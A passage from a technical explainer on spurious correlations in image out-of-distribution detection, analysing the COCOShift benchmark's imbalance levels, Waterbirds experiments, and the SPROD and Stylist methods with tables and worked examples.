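| 50 (balanced) | 1,407 | 1,407 | 7,035 | 7,033 | 40% |
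| 75 | 1,407 | 469 | 4,221 | 4,221 | 67% |
| 90 | 1,407 | 156 | 3,282 | 3,284 | 86% |
| 95 | 1,407 | 74 | 3,036 | 3,037 | 93% |

The rule is never off by more than two images. It also shows that the appendix rounds its counts down, because exactly 400 images in each thinned landscape would give a total of about 4,014 at level 75, which is 207 too few.

The last column shows that 67% of the training images have farm or mountain backgrounds, not the 75% that the level seems to mean. If the share were 75%, the training set would have about 3,752 images, 469 fewer than it does. The difference is clearest in the balanced version, where two of five equal landscapes hold 40% of the images, not 50%.

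If the level is s, and there are a full landscapes and b thinned ones, the share of images in the full landscapes is as / (as + b(1 − s)). This share equals the level only if a = b. The normal birds in the Waterbirds test by Carvalho and colleagues have one common and one rare background, so the level and the share are both 95%. COCOShift has two full landscapes and three thinned ones, so a level of 95% puts slightly less than 95% of the images in the full landscapes.

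The formula probably comes from a dataset with two labels. If the novel images had the opposite distribution, with 74 on farms and 1,407 on rock, then 1,407 of the 1,481 farm images, or 95%, would be normal, and the level would be an ordinary conditional probability. Smeu and colleagues' earlier workshop paper describes the level in terms of the number of samples for each pair of environment and label, which fits this explanation. Training on only the normal images leaves out half of that dataset but still uses the level calculated for all of it.

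### Why there is no correlation to tune

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a definition that makes the difficulty precise. The paper assigns each sample a class label y and a "bias label" b, which here would be the landscape. A spurious correlation exists if the two are dependent in training:

p(y, b) ≠ p(y) p(b)

In COCOShift's training set, the label y is always "normal", so p(y) = 1 and p(y, b) = p(b), where b is the landscape. This means p(y, b) = p(y)p(b) however the images are distributed over the landscapes. The mutual information between label and landscape is 0 bits at every level, and the correlation coefficient is undefined because the label doesn't vary.

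Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, reach the same point from the classifier's side. They describe an image x by its core features x_core and an attribute a, which correspond to content and style, and split the probability of a label into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The middle factor shows how much the style adds to the evidence for the label. With only one label, conditioning on y changes nothing, so all three factors equal 1. A classifier trained on these images would predict "normal" every time, and the landscape couldn't make that prediction more accurate.

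COCOShift varies attribute imbalance, which *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) defines as the underrepresentation of samples with a certain attribute, whether or not the attribute predicts the label. At level 95, farms make up 46% of the training images and rock 2.4%, a ratio of 19 to 1.

The unseen landscapes add another kind of shift. In *Change is Hard*, a test with attributes absent from training measures attribute generalisation. COCOShift's main results therefore combine an imbalance between familiar landscapes with a move to unfamiliar ones. Real datasets often mix kinds of shift too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues list Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance.

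Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods improved robustness to some kinds of shift but not to others. Success on Waterbirds, where the background can mislead a classifier, may therefore not carry over to COCOShift, or the reverse.

### When a detector treats a rare style as new

Imbalance can still cause a detector to make errors, because many detectors treat rare inputs as novel. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) tested this with simulated data in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*. They were studying whether outlier detectors unfairly flag members of a smaller social group, but their data are structured much like COCOShift's.

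They generated 1,000 people in each of two groups, with 15 features per person. Five features depended on the group, like style. Five showed whether the person was an outlier, like content, and five were irrelevant. Either 5% or 10% of each group were outliers. Ding and colleagues then removed members of one group at random, in steps up to 80%, and compared four detectors:

| Detector | How it scores a sample | Effect of thinning one group |
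|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Counts the random cuts needed to separate the sample from the rest | Flags the thinned group far too often |
| Deep autoencoder | Measures how badly a network rebuilds the sample after compressing it | Flags the thinned group too often, but by less |
| LOF | Compares local densities | Flags the thinned group less often |
| FairOD | Works like the autoencoder, with a penalty for treating the groups differently | Hardly changes |

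The isolation forest separates points in a sparse region with fewer cuts, so it gives ordinary members of the thinned group high anomaly scores. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the larger group well because that group contributes most to its training error. Both mechanisms would also apply to food on a rare landscape.

LOF behaves differently because it compares each point only with its surroundings, so a point in a sparse region doesn't look unusual if its neighbours are equally spread out. Part of LOF's result may be specific to this experiment, though, because the detectors ran on data that included the outliers. Ding and colleagues explain that outliers in the thinned group could go undetected because they were close to one another. This can't happen with COCOShift, because its training set has no novel images.

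The experiment also used a milder imbalance than COCOShift. Removing 80% of a group leaves 200 people against 1,000, which is level 83 by COCOShift's formula. Level 95 removes about 95% of the images in each thinned landscape. If the ten foods are equally common, that leaves about seven pictures of each food on rock. A kNN or LOF detector that uses ten neighbours must then compare a new picture of pizza on rock with some pictures that show a different food or landscape.

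A one-class SVM draws a boundary that leaves out a fraction of the training images, and the user sets that fraction. At a setting of 5%, the boundary could leave out every image of two thinned landscapes, since together they make up only 4.9% of the training set at level 95.

For kNN, the effect depends on how many directions the feature vectors vary in. If the images of a landscape are spread evenly over d dimensions, having 19 times fewer of them multiplies the typical distance to a neighbour by 19^(1/d). That factor is 4.4 in two dimensions, 1.34 in ten and 1.06 in fifty. ResNet-18 feature vectors have 512 dimensions, although real images vary in far fewer independent ways. A kNN detector may therefore react only weakly to a large imbalance in image counts.

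### When is imbalance a good substitute?

Imbalance and a true spurious correlation can cause the same mistakes. A classifier that has learned to associate farms with food and rock with electronics will tend to accept a laptop on a farm and reject a pizza on rock. A detector that treats rare landscapes as novel makes the same two errors, even though its training set contained no laptops.

But the same level gives the detector a weaker signal. In the two-label dataset described above, at level 95, normal images outnumber novel ones 19 to 1 on farms, and the ratio is reversed on rock. Changing the background from farm to rock changes the odds that an image is normal by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361. A detector that learns only from normal images can learn only that rock is 19 times rarer than farm. At level 75, the factors of 361 and 19 fall to 9 and 3.

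Training also pushes the classifier to use the background, because doing so reduces its training error. In COCOShift's usual set-up, the feature extractor is a frozen network that is never trained on the skewed data, so it can't learn a shortcut from the imbalance. The imbalance can only affect the detector that runs on the features, or the choice of which features to keep. A network trained from scratch on the skewed images might depend more on the background.

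The design of the test matters just as much. A ROC-AUC computed within one landscape stays the same if all the scores in that landscape shift by a constant. To detect such a shift, a test has to pool the landscapes, so that it compares, for example, pizzas on rock with laptops on farms. The workshop paper by Smeu and colleagues does this in one test environment, a balanced mixture of all five seen landscapes.

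The main results instead average the scores over the four unseen landscapes. Because these landscapes don't occur in training, the imbalance can affect their scores only indirectly. A sports field, for instance, may seem more familiar when pastures dominate the training set than when canyons do. This effect is worth measuring, but Waterbirds and Spawrious test a different one by pairing familiar backgrounds with the wrong class. The indirectness may also partly explain why plain kNN loses only about one point between the balanced version and level 95.

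COCOShift is therefore a reasonable substitute for a spurious correlation if the detector's score depends on how common an input is in the whole training set and the test combines common and rare landscapes. It is a poor substitute if the detector adjusts to local density, or if the goal is to predict how a classifier trained on labels would behave.

### Some landscapes look alike

The level is based on how many images carry each landscape name, whereas a detector works with their appearance. Field is thinned, but the farm group stays full and includes similar scenes such as pastures and rice paddies. Rock loses most of its cliffs and canyons, while mountain keeps its paths and crevasses. Forest is the only thinned landscape that doesn't closely resemble a full one, except perhaps the orchards.

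The imbalance in appearance may thus be smaller than the level suggests, and may differ between thinned landscapes. A builder could check this by measuring how far the feature vectors of each thinned landscape lie from those of farm and mountain. The builder could also change which two landscapes stay full. COCOShift uses only one of the ten possible pairs, so an effect of the level can't be separated from an effect of favouring farms and mountains. With Spawrious, changing which backgrounds went with which dogs affected accuracy a great deal.

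### The training set shrinks as the level rises

Smeu and colleagues create the imbalance by removing images without replacing them. The training set falls from 7,033 images to 3,037, a loss of 57%. If a detector does worse at level 95 than on the balanced version, the cause might be the imbalance, the smaller training set or both.

Most of the loss comes at the first step:

| Change of level | Images removed | Reduction in the training set |
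|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75 | 2,812 | 40% |
| 75 to 90 | 937 | 22% |
| 90 to 95 | 247 | 8% |

A comparison between levels 90 and 95 is much cleaner than one between 50 and 75, because going from 90 to 95 hardly changes the total number of images, though it still halves the number in each thinned landscape.

The validation sets shrink from 880 images to 379 but stay about an eighth the size of the training sets, which suggests that they have the same imbalance. If so, any setting chosen on them could also change with the level.

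Feature distributions are also harder to estimate in small landscapes, which matters for methods like Stylist that compare these distributions between landscapes. The standard error of a feature's average is about 4.4 times larger with 74 images than with 1,407, if the feature varies equally in both, so some of the differences between landscapes at level 95 will be noise.

Two additional series of training sets would separate size from imbalance. The first would keep the landscapes balanced and reduce only the total, to 4,221, 3,284 and 3,037 images. The second would keep the total at 3,037 and change only the distribution:

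| Level | Each full landscape | Each thinned landscape |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 607 | 607 |
| 75 | 1,012 | 337 |
| 90 | 1,302 | 145 |
| 95 | 1,407 | 74 |

Neither series needs new images, because no landscape needs more than the 1,407 it already has. If scores fall only in the first series, the cause is the amount of data, and if they fall only in the second, the cause is the imbalance. The builder should also draw each set several times, because so few images on rock remain at level 95.

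The second series would still leave few images in the thinned landscapes, and avoiding that would take a larger dataset. Keeping 1,407 images in each thinned landscape at level 95 would require about 26,700 in each full one. Pasting makes this possible in principle, because the same object can go onto many backgrounds, but repeated objects add less variety than new ones.

### The CLIP filter

The filter is useful because many COCO cut-outs are hard to recognise without their surroundings. If an orange blob were labelled "carrot", the correct answer would be arbitrary. Testing the object on white as well as on the landscape helps ensure that CLIP isn't relying on the background.

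The filter also selects pictures that are easy for CLIP. This may favor detectors that use features from CLIP, or from similar models trained on images and captions, over detectors that use ResNet. CLIP's features score much higher on COCOShift, at 94.5 against 79.8 for ResNet-18 with kNN at level 95, but they also lead on DomainNet, where Smeu and colleagues report no such filter. It is unclear how much of the lead on COCOShift comes from the filter. Having people check a sample of the rejected pictures, or repeating the selection with a different model, would help to show this.

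The merged picture also has to pass the test, which creates a subtler problem. If CLIP often misses broccoli in a forest but recognises it on a glacier, the filter will reject more broccoli pictures with forest backgrounds, and the mix of foods will differ between landscapes. It would also remove the pictures whose backgrounds make the object hardest to recognise, which are the hardest cases for a detector that should ignore style. Publishing the share of pictures rejected for each food and landscape would show how large these effects are.

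### The 2023 workshop version

The first COCOShift differed from the current one. The workshop paper by Smeu and colleagues describes five levels, from 50% to 100%, and between 34,800 and 43,600 images per version. *Stylist* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the longer paper, had dropped the 100% level by October 2023 and listed the same image counts as the version published at WACV 2025.

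The workshop totals cover training, validation and test images, so they can't be compared with the 7,033 training images of the later dataset. In total, the later dataset has 22,549 images in the balanced version and 18,052 at level 95, about half as many as the workshop versions. The CLIP filter, which the workshop paper doesn't mention, might account for some of the difference.

The smallest workshop version has 20% fewer images than the largest. In the later dataset, the training set shrinks by 57% between the balanced version and level 95, but the total also falls by only 20% because the large test set stays the same size. The workshop version's training set may have shrunk by a similar proportion, but Smeu and colleagues don't break down its totals, so the size of the loss is unknown.

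The 100% level is a different kind of test because, by the formula, it leaves no images in the thinned landscapes. With the later dataset's counts, all 2,814 training images would show farms or mountains, and rock, forest and field would become unseen styles. Stylist would have one pair of landscapes to compare instead of ten. At 95%, a detector still has 74 pictures of food on rock.

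## What happens to detection as the correlation rises?

If a detector relies on style, it should make more errors as the link between style and class gets stronger. Ming and colleagues tested this in 2021 with training sets that had two labelled classes and so, unlike COCOShift, a real correlation to vary. At each correlation level, they trained a ResNet-18 classifier four times and used its energy score to detect OOD images.

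### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

A spurious OOD input, such as a boat on water, shares only its style with the training images. A non-spurious one, such as a cat indoors, shares neither style nor content. The tests used these images:

| Training data | Spurious OOD | Non-spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land and water scenes | House numbers (SVHN) and two collections of scenes (LSUN and iSUN) |
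| CelebA, grey hair or other hair | Bald men | The same three collections |
| ColorMNIST, digits 0 and 1 | Other digits on the same background colours | Textures, LSUN and iSUN |

The Waterbirds test doesn't quite match the boat example. Its spurious inputs come from Places, which also supplied the backgrounds for the training images, so the task is mainly to detect that the bird is missing, rather than that an unknown object has replaced it.

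### Waterbirds at three levels

The level r is the share of each kind of bird that appears on its matching background. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with the standard deviation over the four runs. Random guessing would give an FPR95 of 95%.

| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water (spurious) | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 74.4 ± 12.5 |
| iSUN | 19.7 ± 10.7 | 43.2 ± 12.5 | 57.4 ± 15.5 |
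| LSUN | 22.6 ± 12.1 | 43.3 ± 16.7 | 52.7 ± 13.7 |
| SVHN | 15.3 ± 5.1 | 25.5 ± 8.1 | 43.9 ± 23.8 |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation severely worsens detection of both kinds of input. The averages support this, but the evidence is weaker for the spurious inputs. FPR95 for the spurious inputs rises by 14.5 points between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. That difference has a standard error of about 9 points, given four runs at each level and standard deviations of about 12. The 38-point rise for iSUN has a similar standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

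Nearly all of the rise in FPR95 for spurious inputs comes before r = 0.7. This is surprising, because at 0.7 the background carries only about a fifth of the information about the class that it carries at 0.9. FPR95 also hasn't reached a ceiling, since it could still rise by 20 points. But the runs vary too much to show that the effect levels off, and the results are also compatible with a further rise of 10 points between 0.7 and 0.9.

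The correlation also accounts for only a small part of the errors on spurious inputs. At r = 0.5 the background does not predict the kind of bird, yet the detector still accepts 60% of the empty landscapes. One likely reason is that the classifier was trained only to tell two kinds of bird apart, not to decide whether a picture contains a bird, and landscape fills much of every training image.

### Why do house numbers get harder to detect?

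The average FPR95 for the three non-spurious sets rises from 19% to 51%, more than twice the rise for spurious inputs. Reliance on backgrounds doesn't obviously explain this, because images of house numbers don't contain lakes or forests.

The ROC-AUC scores suggest that the change comes partly from the familiar images. For iSUN, ROC-AUC stays at about 92 between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7, while FPR95 more than doubles. FPR95 depends on the familiar images with the lowest confidence, because the threshold is set to keep 95% of all familiar images. A classifier that relies on backgrounds will be unsure about waterbirds on land, and these images can lower the threshold.

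Suppose 10 of 100 familiar images show such birds and have very low confidence. To keep 95 images, the threshold must drop low enough to accept five of these birds, which also lets in many house numbers. ROC-AUC changes much less, because the other 90 familiar images still score above the house numbers. Separate scores for the four combinations of bird and background would test this explanation, but Ming and colleagues don't report them. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the ROC-AUC for iSUN also drops, to 82.5, at r = 0.9.

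The network's labels for the empty landscapes are more direct evidence of a shortcut. It labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. In the usual version of Waterbirds, landbirds are by far the larger class, so a general bias towards that class couldn't produce the 93.9% figure. Comparing these percentages with those at r = 0.5 would show how much of this behaviour the correlation caused.

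Ordinary accuracy gave little warning of any of this. It fell from 96.9% at r = 0.5 to 94.7% at r = 0.9.

### ColorMNIST and CelebA

ColorMNIST puts handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, whereas Colored MNIST, described earlier, colours the digits. ColorMNIST also defines r differently. The digit 0 has a red background with probability r and a purple one with probability r, and the digit 1 has green and pink backgrounds with the same probabilities. The share of digits on a matching colour is therefore 2r, so r can't exceed 0.5. The three levels of r, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, give shares of 50%, 70% and 90%, the same as in the Waterbirds experiment.

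| Share of digits on a matching colour | FPR95, spurious OOD | FPR95, iSUN | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 99.98 |
| 70% | 13.5 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 99.99 |
| 90% | 30.5 ± 10.4 | 6.7 ± 4.2 | 99.97 |

This is the clearest evidence that the correlation itself harms detection, because the runs differ much less and the test images are the right kind, new objects in a familiar style. About two thirds of the rise comes after the 70% level, which is the opposite of the pattern on Waterbirds and closer to what we would expect from how much information the background carries. Accuracy doesn't change at all, so checking only how well the network classifies zeros and ones would not reveal the problem.

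The CelebA results provide little evidence about the effect of correlation strength. FPR95 for bald men is 71.3 ± 4.1% at r of about 0.8 and 70.2 ± 1.8% at 0.7, a difference well within the variation between runs. The results do confirm that spurious inputs are harder to detect than others, since FPR95 for the three non-spurious sets is between 6 and 19% at r of about 0.8.

The network classified 86.5% of the bald men as having grey hair, which Ming and colleagues attribute to the correlation between grey hair and being male. Age could also contribute, since bald men are older on average than other men and some still have grey hair at the sides of the head. A network that responded to wrinkles or to the remaining hair would make the same prediction without using gender.

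### Which scores are most affected?

The energy score depends on the classifier's outputs, which the correlation can distort directly. Ming and colleagues therefore compared it with two other output-based scores and two that use the network's internal features. ODIN, the only one not yet introduced, rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly alters the image before measuring softmax confidence. The table gives FPR95 for spurious and non-spurious inputs, in that order:

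| Score | Based on | ColorMNIST, r = 0.45 | Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | CelebA, r ≈ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Outputs | 43.0 / 3.2 | 74.7 / 47.5 | 83.7 / 22.6 |
| ODIN | Outputs | 38.1 / 1.9 | 77.3 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 11.5 |
| Energy | Outputs | 30.5 / 7.7 | 74.2 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 15.0 / 0.04 | 69.4 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 2.3 |
| Gram matrices | Features | 4.3 / 0.05 | 58.3 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 3.1 |

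Using the network's features instead of its softmax confidence almost solves the detection of non-spurious inputs. On Waterbirds, switching to the Mahalanobis distance in feature space cuts FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8%. The features evidently still distinguish a house number from a bird in a landscape, even when the final output is confident. For spurious inputs, the same switch only reduces FPR95 from 74.7% to 69.4%.

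Ming and colleagues credit the Mahalanobis distance with the largest improvement on spurious inputs, but in their results Gram matrices do better on two of the three datasets. On the third, CelebA, Gram matrices do little better than softmax confidence, and the energy score has the lowest FPR95. A user therefore couldn't rely on results from one dataset to choose the best detector for spurious inputs on another.

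### How can style alone produce high confidence?

Ming and colleagues also show mathematically why a classifier can be very sure about an input with no relevant content. Their model has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, with content z_inv and style z_e that both follow normal distributions:

z_inv ~ N(y·μ_inv, σ_inv²I)

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I)

The average content of a class, y·μ_inv, is the same in every environment, but the average style, y·μ_e, and its variance can differ. An ideal classifier would use only content. The proof shows that comparing environments to find features with a stable relation to the class may not lead to this classifier, because a particular mixture of style features can look just as stable as content.

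An example with two style features makes this easier to see. Let both features have variance 1, and give class 1 these averages (class −1 has the same values with the signs reversed):

| | Style feature 1 | Style feature 2 | 0.6 × feature 1 + 0.8 × feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Environment 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Each feature reverses its relation to the class between the two environments, so neither looks reliable on its own. The mixture in the last column contains no content, but its average and variance are the same in both environments, so nothing in the training data identifies it as style.

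In general, the shortcut is a direction p of length 1, and the projection pᵀz_e measures how far a sample's style lies along it. The direction satisfies

pᵀμ_e / σ_e² = β

for the same positive number β in every environment. In the example, p = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1. The best classifier that uses both content and this projection then gives the projection a weight of 2β in every environment.

Now consider a new object whose content favours neither class. With η as the proportion of samples in class 1, the classifier's confidence in class 1 is

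P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2β·pᵀz_e + log(η/(1 − η))))

Only the style remains in this formula. For any confidence c between 0 and 1, some style produces exactly that confidence:

pᵀz_e = (1/2β) · log(c(1 − η) / (η(1 − c)))

When the classes are equally common, the term for η disappears. If β = 1, a confidence of 99% requires a projection of ½ log 99, or about 2.3. In the example, the styles that accompany class 1 have an average projection of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. About a tenth of them have projections above 2.3, and an unknown object in those surroundings would get at least 99% confidence. With β = 2, a projection of 1.15 would be enough.

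The shortcut can also predict better than content during training. The proof shows that, when classes are equally common, a classifier using only the shortcut has a lower error than one using only content in any environment where σ_e·β > ‖μ_inv‖/σ_inv. The shortcut in the example is right 84% of the time, so training favours it over any content that is right less often.

### What the theorem assumes

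The proof requires that there be no more environments than style dimensions and that the environments' average styles be linearly independent. In the example, a third environment would usually expose the shortcut. If its averages were 1 and −2, the mixture would average −1 for class 1, and the mixture's relation to the class would no longer be stable. But real images have far more than two style dimensions, so a dataset with a handful of environments, such as DomainNet, could easily meet these requirements.

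The theorem shows that high-confidence inputs exist, but not how common they are or that a neural network will find the shortcut. It doesn't include the correlation level r, so it can't predict how quickly errors should rise between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, though a stronger link between style and class would correspond roughly to a larger β.

A more important restriction is that the theorem concerns class probabilities, not distance from the training data. In the model, an unknown object's content is at a right angle to the direction that separates the two classes, but it can be far from both classes. A detector that measured this distance could reject the object even if the classifier assigned 99% probability to one class. The theorem therefore explains the failure of output-based scores better than it explains the poor results of the Mahalanobis distance on Waterbirds.

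Because the shortcut looks invariant, methods that search for invariant features may keep it. Ming and colleagues retrained their networks with five such methods, including invariant risk minimisation and group DRO. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, group DRO did best, but it only reduced FPR95 for spurious inputs from 74.2% to 70.8%, with standard deviations above 11 points. On CelebA, it reduced the rate from 71.3% to 68.8%.

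These small gains fit the theorem, but there was also limited room for improvement. FPR95 on Waterbirds was already about 60% at r = 0.5, so a method that removed the whole effect of the correlation might lower it by only about 14 points.

### Why does COCOShift show such a small effect?

The detectors that Smeu and colleagues ran on COCOShift hardly respond to its level. These are the ROC-AUC scores of plain kNN on unseen landscapes, with all features kept:

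| Training set | ResNet-18 features | CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80.9 | 95.1 |
| Level 75 | 80.4 | 94.9 |
| Level 95 | 79.8 | 94.5 |

The score falls by 1.1 points with ResNet-18 and by 0.5 with CLIP. The fair comparison is with the 2021 ROC-AUC scores, not FPR95. As r rose from 0.5 to 0.9, ROC-AUC for spurious inputs fell from 88.5 to 79.8 on Waterbirds and from 98.3 to 86.7 on ColorMNIST.

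Even the 1.1 points may overstate the effect of the imbalance, because the training set also shrinks as the level rises. The published scores don't include the spread over different draws of the training set.

Three differences between the experiments could explain the gap. In the 2021 study, the classifiers learned from class labels, training on the skewed images shaped their features, and the spurious test images had familiar styles. The COCOShift experiments withhold class labels, use frozen features, and have unseen landscapes in the main test. These differences occur together, so the two studies can't show which matters most. A later study varies two of them on Waterbirds.

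### Frozen features and stronger correlations

In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) compared 11 existing detectors with their own method, SPROD. They tested the detectors at correlation levels of 50% and 90%, on frozen networks and on networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds. The training sets for the two levels each have 4,795 images and nearly the same class sizes, so the amount of data can't explain a difference in results between the levels.

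They found that detection generally got worse at the higher level, as in 2021, and that the drop was larger for output-based scores. Fine-tuning generally made detection worse too, especially for feature-based scores, which supports the idea that training on the skewed images damages otherwise useful features. But freezing the network didn't protect the output-based scores, because the part of the classifier that turns features into class scores is still trained on correlated labels.

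The results at 90% help explain COCOShift. With a frozen ResNet-50, kNN has a ROC-AUC of 98.6 out of 100 on spurious inputs, so it can have lost at most 1.4 points compared with the 50% level. The test images show familiar kinds of landscape, so COCOShift's unseen styles aren't necessary for a small effect. Frozen features and a detector that ignores labels may be enough. The evidence is weaker for ResNet-18, the network used in COCOShift, because kNN scores 93.9 with it and could have lost up to 6.1 points.

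A direct test could use COCOShift, correlating individual foods with landscapes while keeping the total number of images equal across landscapes. For example, it could place most cakes on farms and most carrots on rock. Comparing kNN without labels to a classifier trained to name the foods on the same images would show what the labels contribute. Repeating both with a fine-tuned network would show the effect of freezing the network.

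### Are spurious inputs still hard to detect?

Zohrabi and colleagues extended the comparison to three more datasets. UrbanCars places cars from the city or the country on backgrounds and beside objects that usually match, with a correlation of 95%. Animals MetaCoCo contains photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, and each test holds out two kinds as unfamiliar. Spurious ImageNet consists of pictures such as bird feeders without birds, which classifiers mistake for one of 100 familiar classes. These are the ROC-AUC scores for spurious inputs with a frozen ResNet-50:

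| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 |
| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| kNN | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| SPROD | 98.8 | 61.6 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 85.3 |

Spurious inputs are no longer hard to detect on Waterbirds. kNN on a frozen network has an FPR95 of 4.8%, whereas the best score in the 2021 comparison had 58.3% at a weaker correlation. The choice of network also affects detection. The Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 69.1% with ResNet-18, almost the same as in 2021, but 49.2% with ResNet-50 and 2.5% with a small version of DINOv2, a newer model trained on images without labels.

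Part of this success may come from how the test images were made. Every familiar Waterbirds image contains a pasted bird, while the unfamiliar ones are ordinary landscape photographs. A detector could succeed by detecting cut edges, or the absence of any large object, without recognising birds. In UrbanCars, the unfamiliar images also contain a pasted object, which removes these clues, and kNN's FPR95 is 42.5%. Pasting boats and dogs onto the Waterbirds backgrounds would make the test stricter and closer to the original definition of spurious OOD.

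CelebA remains hard for every detector. Even SPROD, when set to accept 95% of familiar faces, also accepts 93.7% of bald men. This version of CelebA separates blond from non-blond hair, so its scores aren't comparable with the 2021 scores for grey hair. A classifier that labels a bald man "non-blond" is also arguably right, since that class covers every hair colour except blond.

For spurious inputs, the advantage of feature-based scores that Ming and colleagues found in 2021 doesn't extend to datasets with many classes. On Spurious ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance scores 25 points below softmax confidence, and on Animals MetaCoCo, kNN and softmax confidence are level. For non-spurious inputs, the advantage holds on all five datasets. The Mahalanobis distance and kNN score between 97.5 and 100, while softmax confidence scores between 52.6 and 94.9.

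### Distance or probability?

SPROD first represents each class by a prototype, the average feature vector of its training images. Within each class, it finds the images that lie closer to another class's prototype and gives them their own prototype. It then reassigns every image in the class to the nearest of the class's prototypes and recalculates the averages. Waterbirds on land may therefore get a different prototype from waterbirds on water, even without background labels. SPROD treats an image far from every prototype as unfamiliar.

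Zohrabi and colleagues used these prototypes to compare distance and probability directly. They kept the network, features and prototypes the same but converted the distances into class probabilities with a softmax. Detection became much worse, especially on the two-class datasets.

A background that resembles one class more than the other can make an image look familiar even when it is far from both, as the 2021 theorem suggests. Suppose a waterbird on land lies 0.5 from the nearest waterbird prototype and 0.7 from the nearest landbird prototype, while the corresponding distances for an empty lake are 0.9 and 1.3. The lake is less familiar by distance, but the softmax gives it a confidence of 60%, compared with 55% for the bird, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two distances.

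The first stage alone, with one prototype per class, was competitive at a correlation of 50%. All versions did worse at 90%, but the full method declined less. It needs class labels for the training images, so it couldn't run in its usual form on COCOShift.

### The effect of the level in very small datasets

In an additional experiment on Waterbirds with frozen CLIP features, the apparent effect of the correlation changed direction depending on the number of images in each conflicting group. Zohrabi and colleagues held that number fixed while comparing correlation levels of 50% and 90%. With very few images per group, SPROD did slightly better at 90%, but by four images per group, it did better at 50%.

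The likely reason, which they also suggest, is that the training set grows with the correlation. With one image in each conflicting group, the dataset has 4 images at the 50% level but 20 at the 90% level, because the matching groups are nine times larger. The extra images make the prototypes more stable and can outweigh the harm from the correlation.

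## Can a detector be made to ignore style?

SPROD relies on class labels, which a novelty detector doesn't have. Stylist, by Smeu and colleagues, instead uses environment labels to discard features that vary between environments.

### How Stylist ranks features

The method runs on feature vectors from a frozen network and has four steps:

1. In each training environment, make a histogram of each feature's values.
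2. For each feature, measure the Wasserstein distance between its histograms in every pair of environments.
3. Average these distances to get the feature's score.
4. Delete the features with the highest scores and run the detector on the others.

With f_i(a) for the histogram of feature i in environment a, the score is

score_i = average of W( f_i(a), f_i(b) ) over all pairs a ≠ b

The Wasserstein distance W between two histograms is the average distance the values would have to move to turn one into the other. COCOShift's five seen landscapes give ten pairs, and DomainNet's four seen styles give six.

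Suppose a network has only two features, one that responds to greenery and one that responds to straight edges. Three pictures of food in each of three landscapes have these values, listed in the same order for both features:

| Landscape | Greenery | Straight edges |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 5, 8 |
| Mountain | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 6, 8 |
| Rock | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 5, 8 |

When the lists are equally long, the distance is the average gap between their sorted values. For greenery, the distance is 4 between farm and mountain, 6 between farm and rock, and 2 between mountain and rock, so the score, which is their average, is 4. For straight edges, the three distances are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, so the score is 0.44. Stylist deletes greenery because its score is higher.

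Two test pictures come from a garden, a landscape not seen in training. A pizza in front of a thick hedge has the values (13, 5), and a laptop on a lawn has (10, 11). With both features, the pizza is 5 away from its nearest training picture and the laptop is 3.2 away, so a nearest-neighbour detector ranks the pizza as more novel. With straight edges alone, the distances are 0 for the pizza and 3 for the laptop, so the detector correctly ranks the laptop as more novel.

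### What Stylist assumes

Stylist relies on a network whose features capture both content and style, and on style differing more than content between environments. Otherwise it may delete features that carry content, as in the airport example.

Even when these assumptions hold, the ranking can miss a style feature that doesn't vary in training. A feature that responds to sea water would be close to zero on farms, mountains and rocks. It would get a low score, be kept, and then cause errors at the seaside. The training environments therefore have to vary in roughly the same ways as the unseen ones.

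Stylist also scores each feature separately. Two features can each have the same histogram in every landscape, yet rise and fall together in forests and move in opposite directions on rock. Their combination then reveals the landscape, but neither feature gets a high score.

### How much does it help?

The table shows ROC-AUC on unseen styles with ResNet-18, before and after selection:

| Detector | fMoW | DomainNet | COCOShift, level 95 |
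|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 46.9 → 54.3 | 50.4 → 51.4 | 52.6 → 58.4 |
| LOF | 58.0 → 60.8 | 51.1 → 52.0 | 83.4 → 86.5 |
| kNN | 59.0 → 60.3 | 50.6 → 50.8 | 79.8 → 85.1 |
| kNN on normalised vectors | 41.9 → 49.9 | 52.5 → 52.8 | 86.2 → 86.2 |

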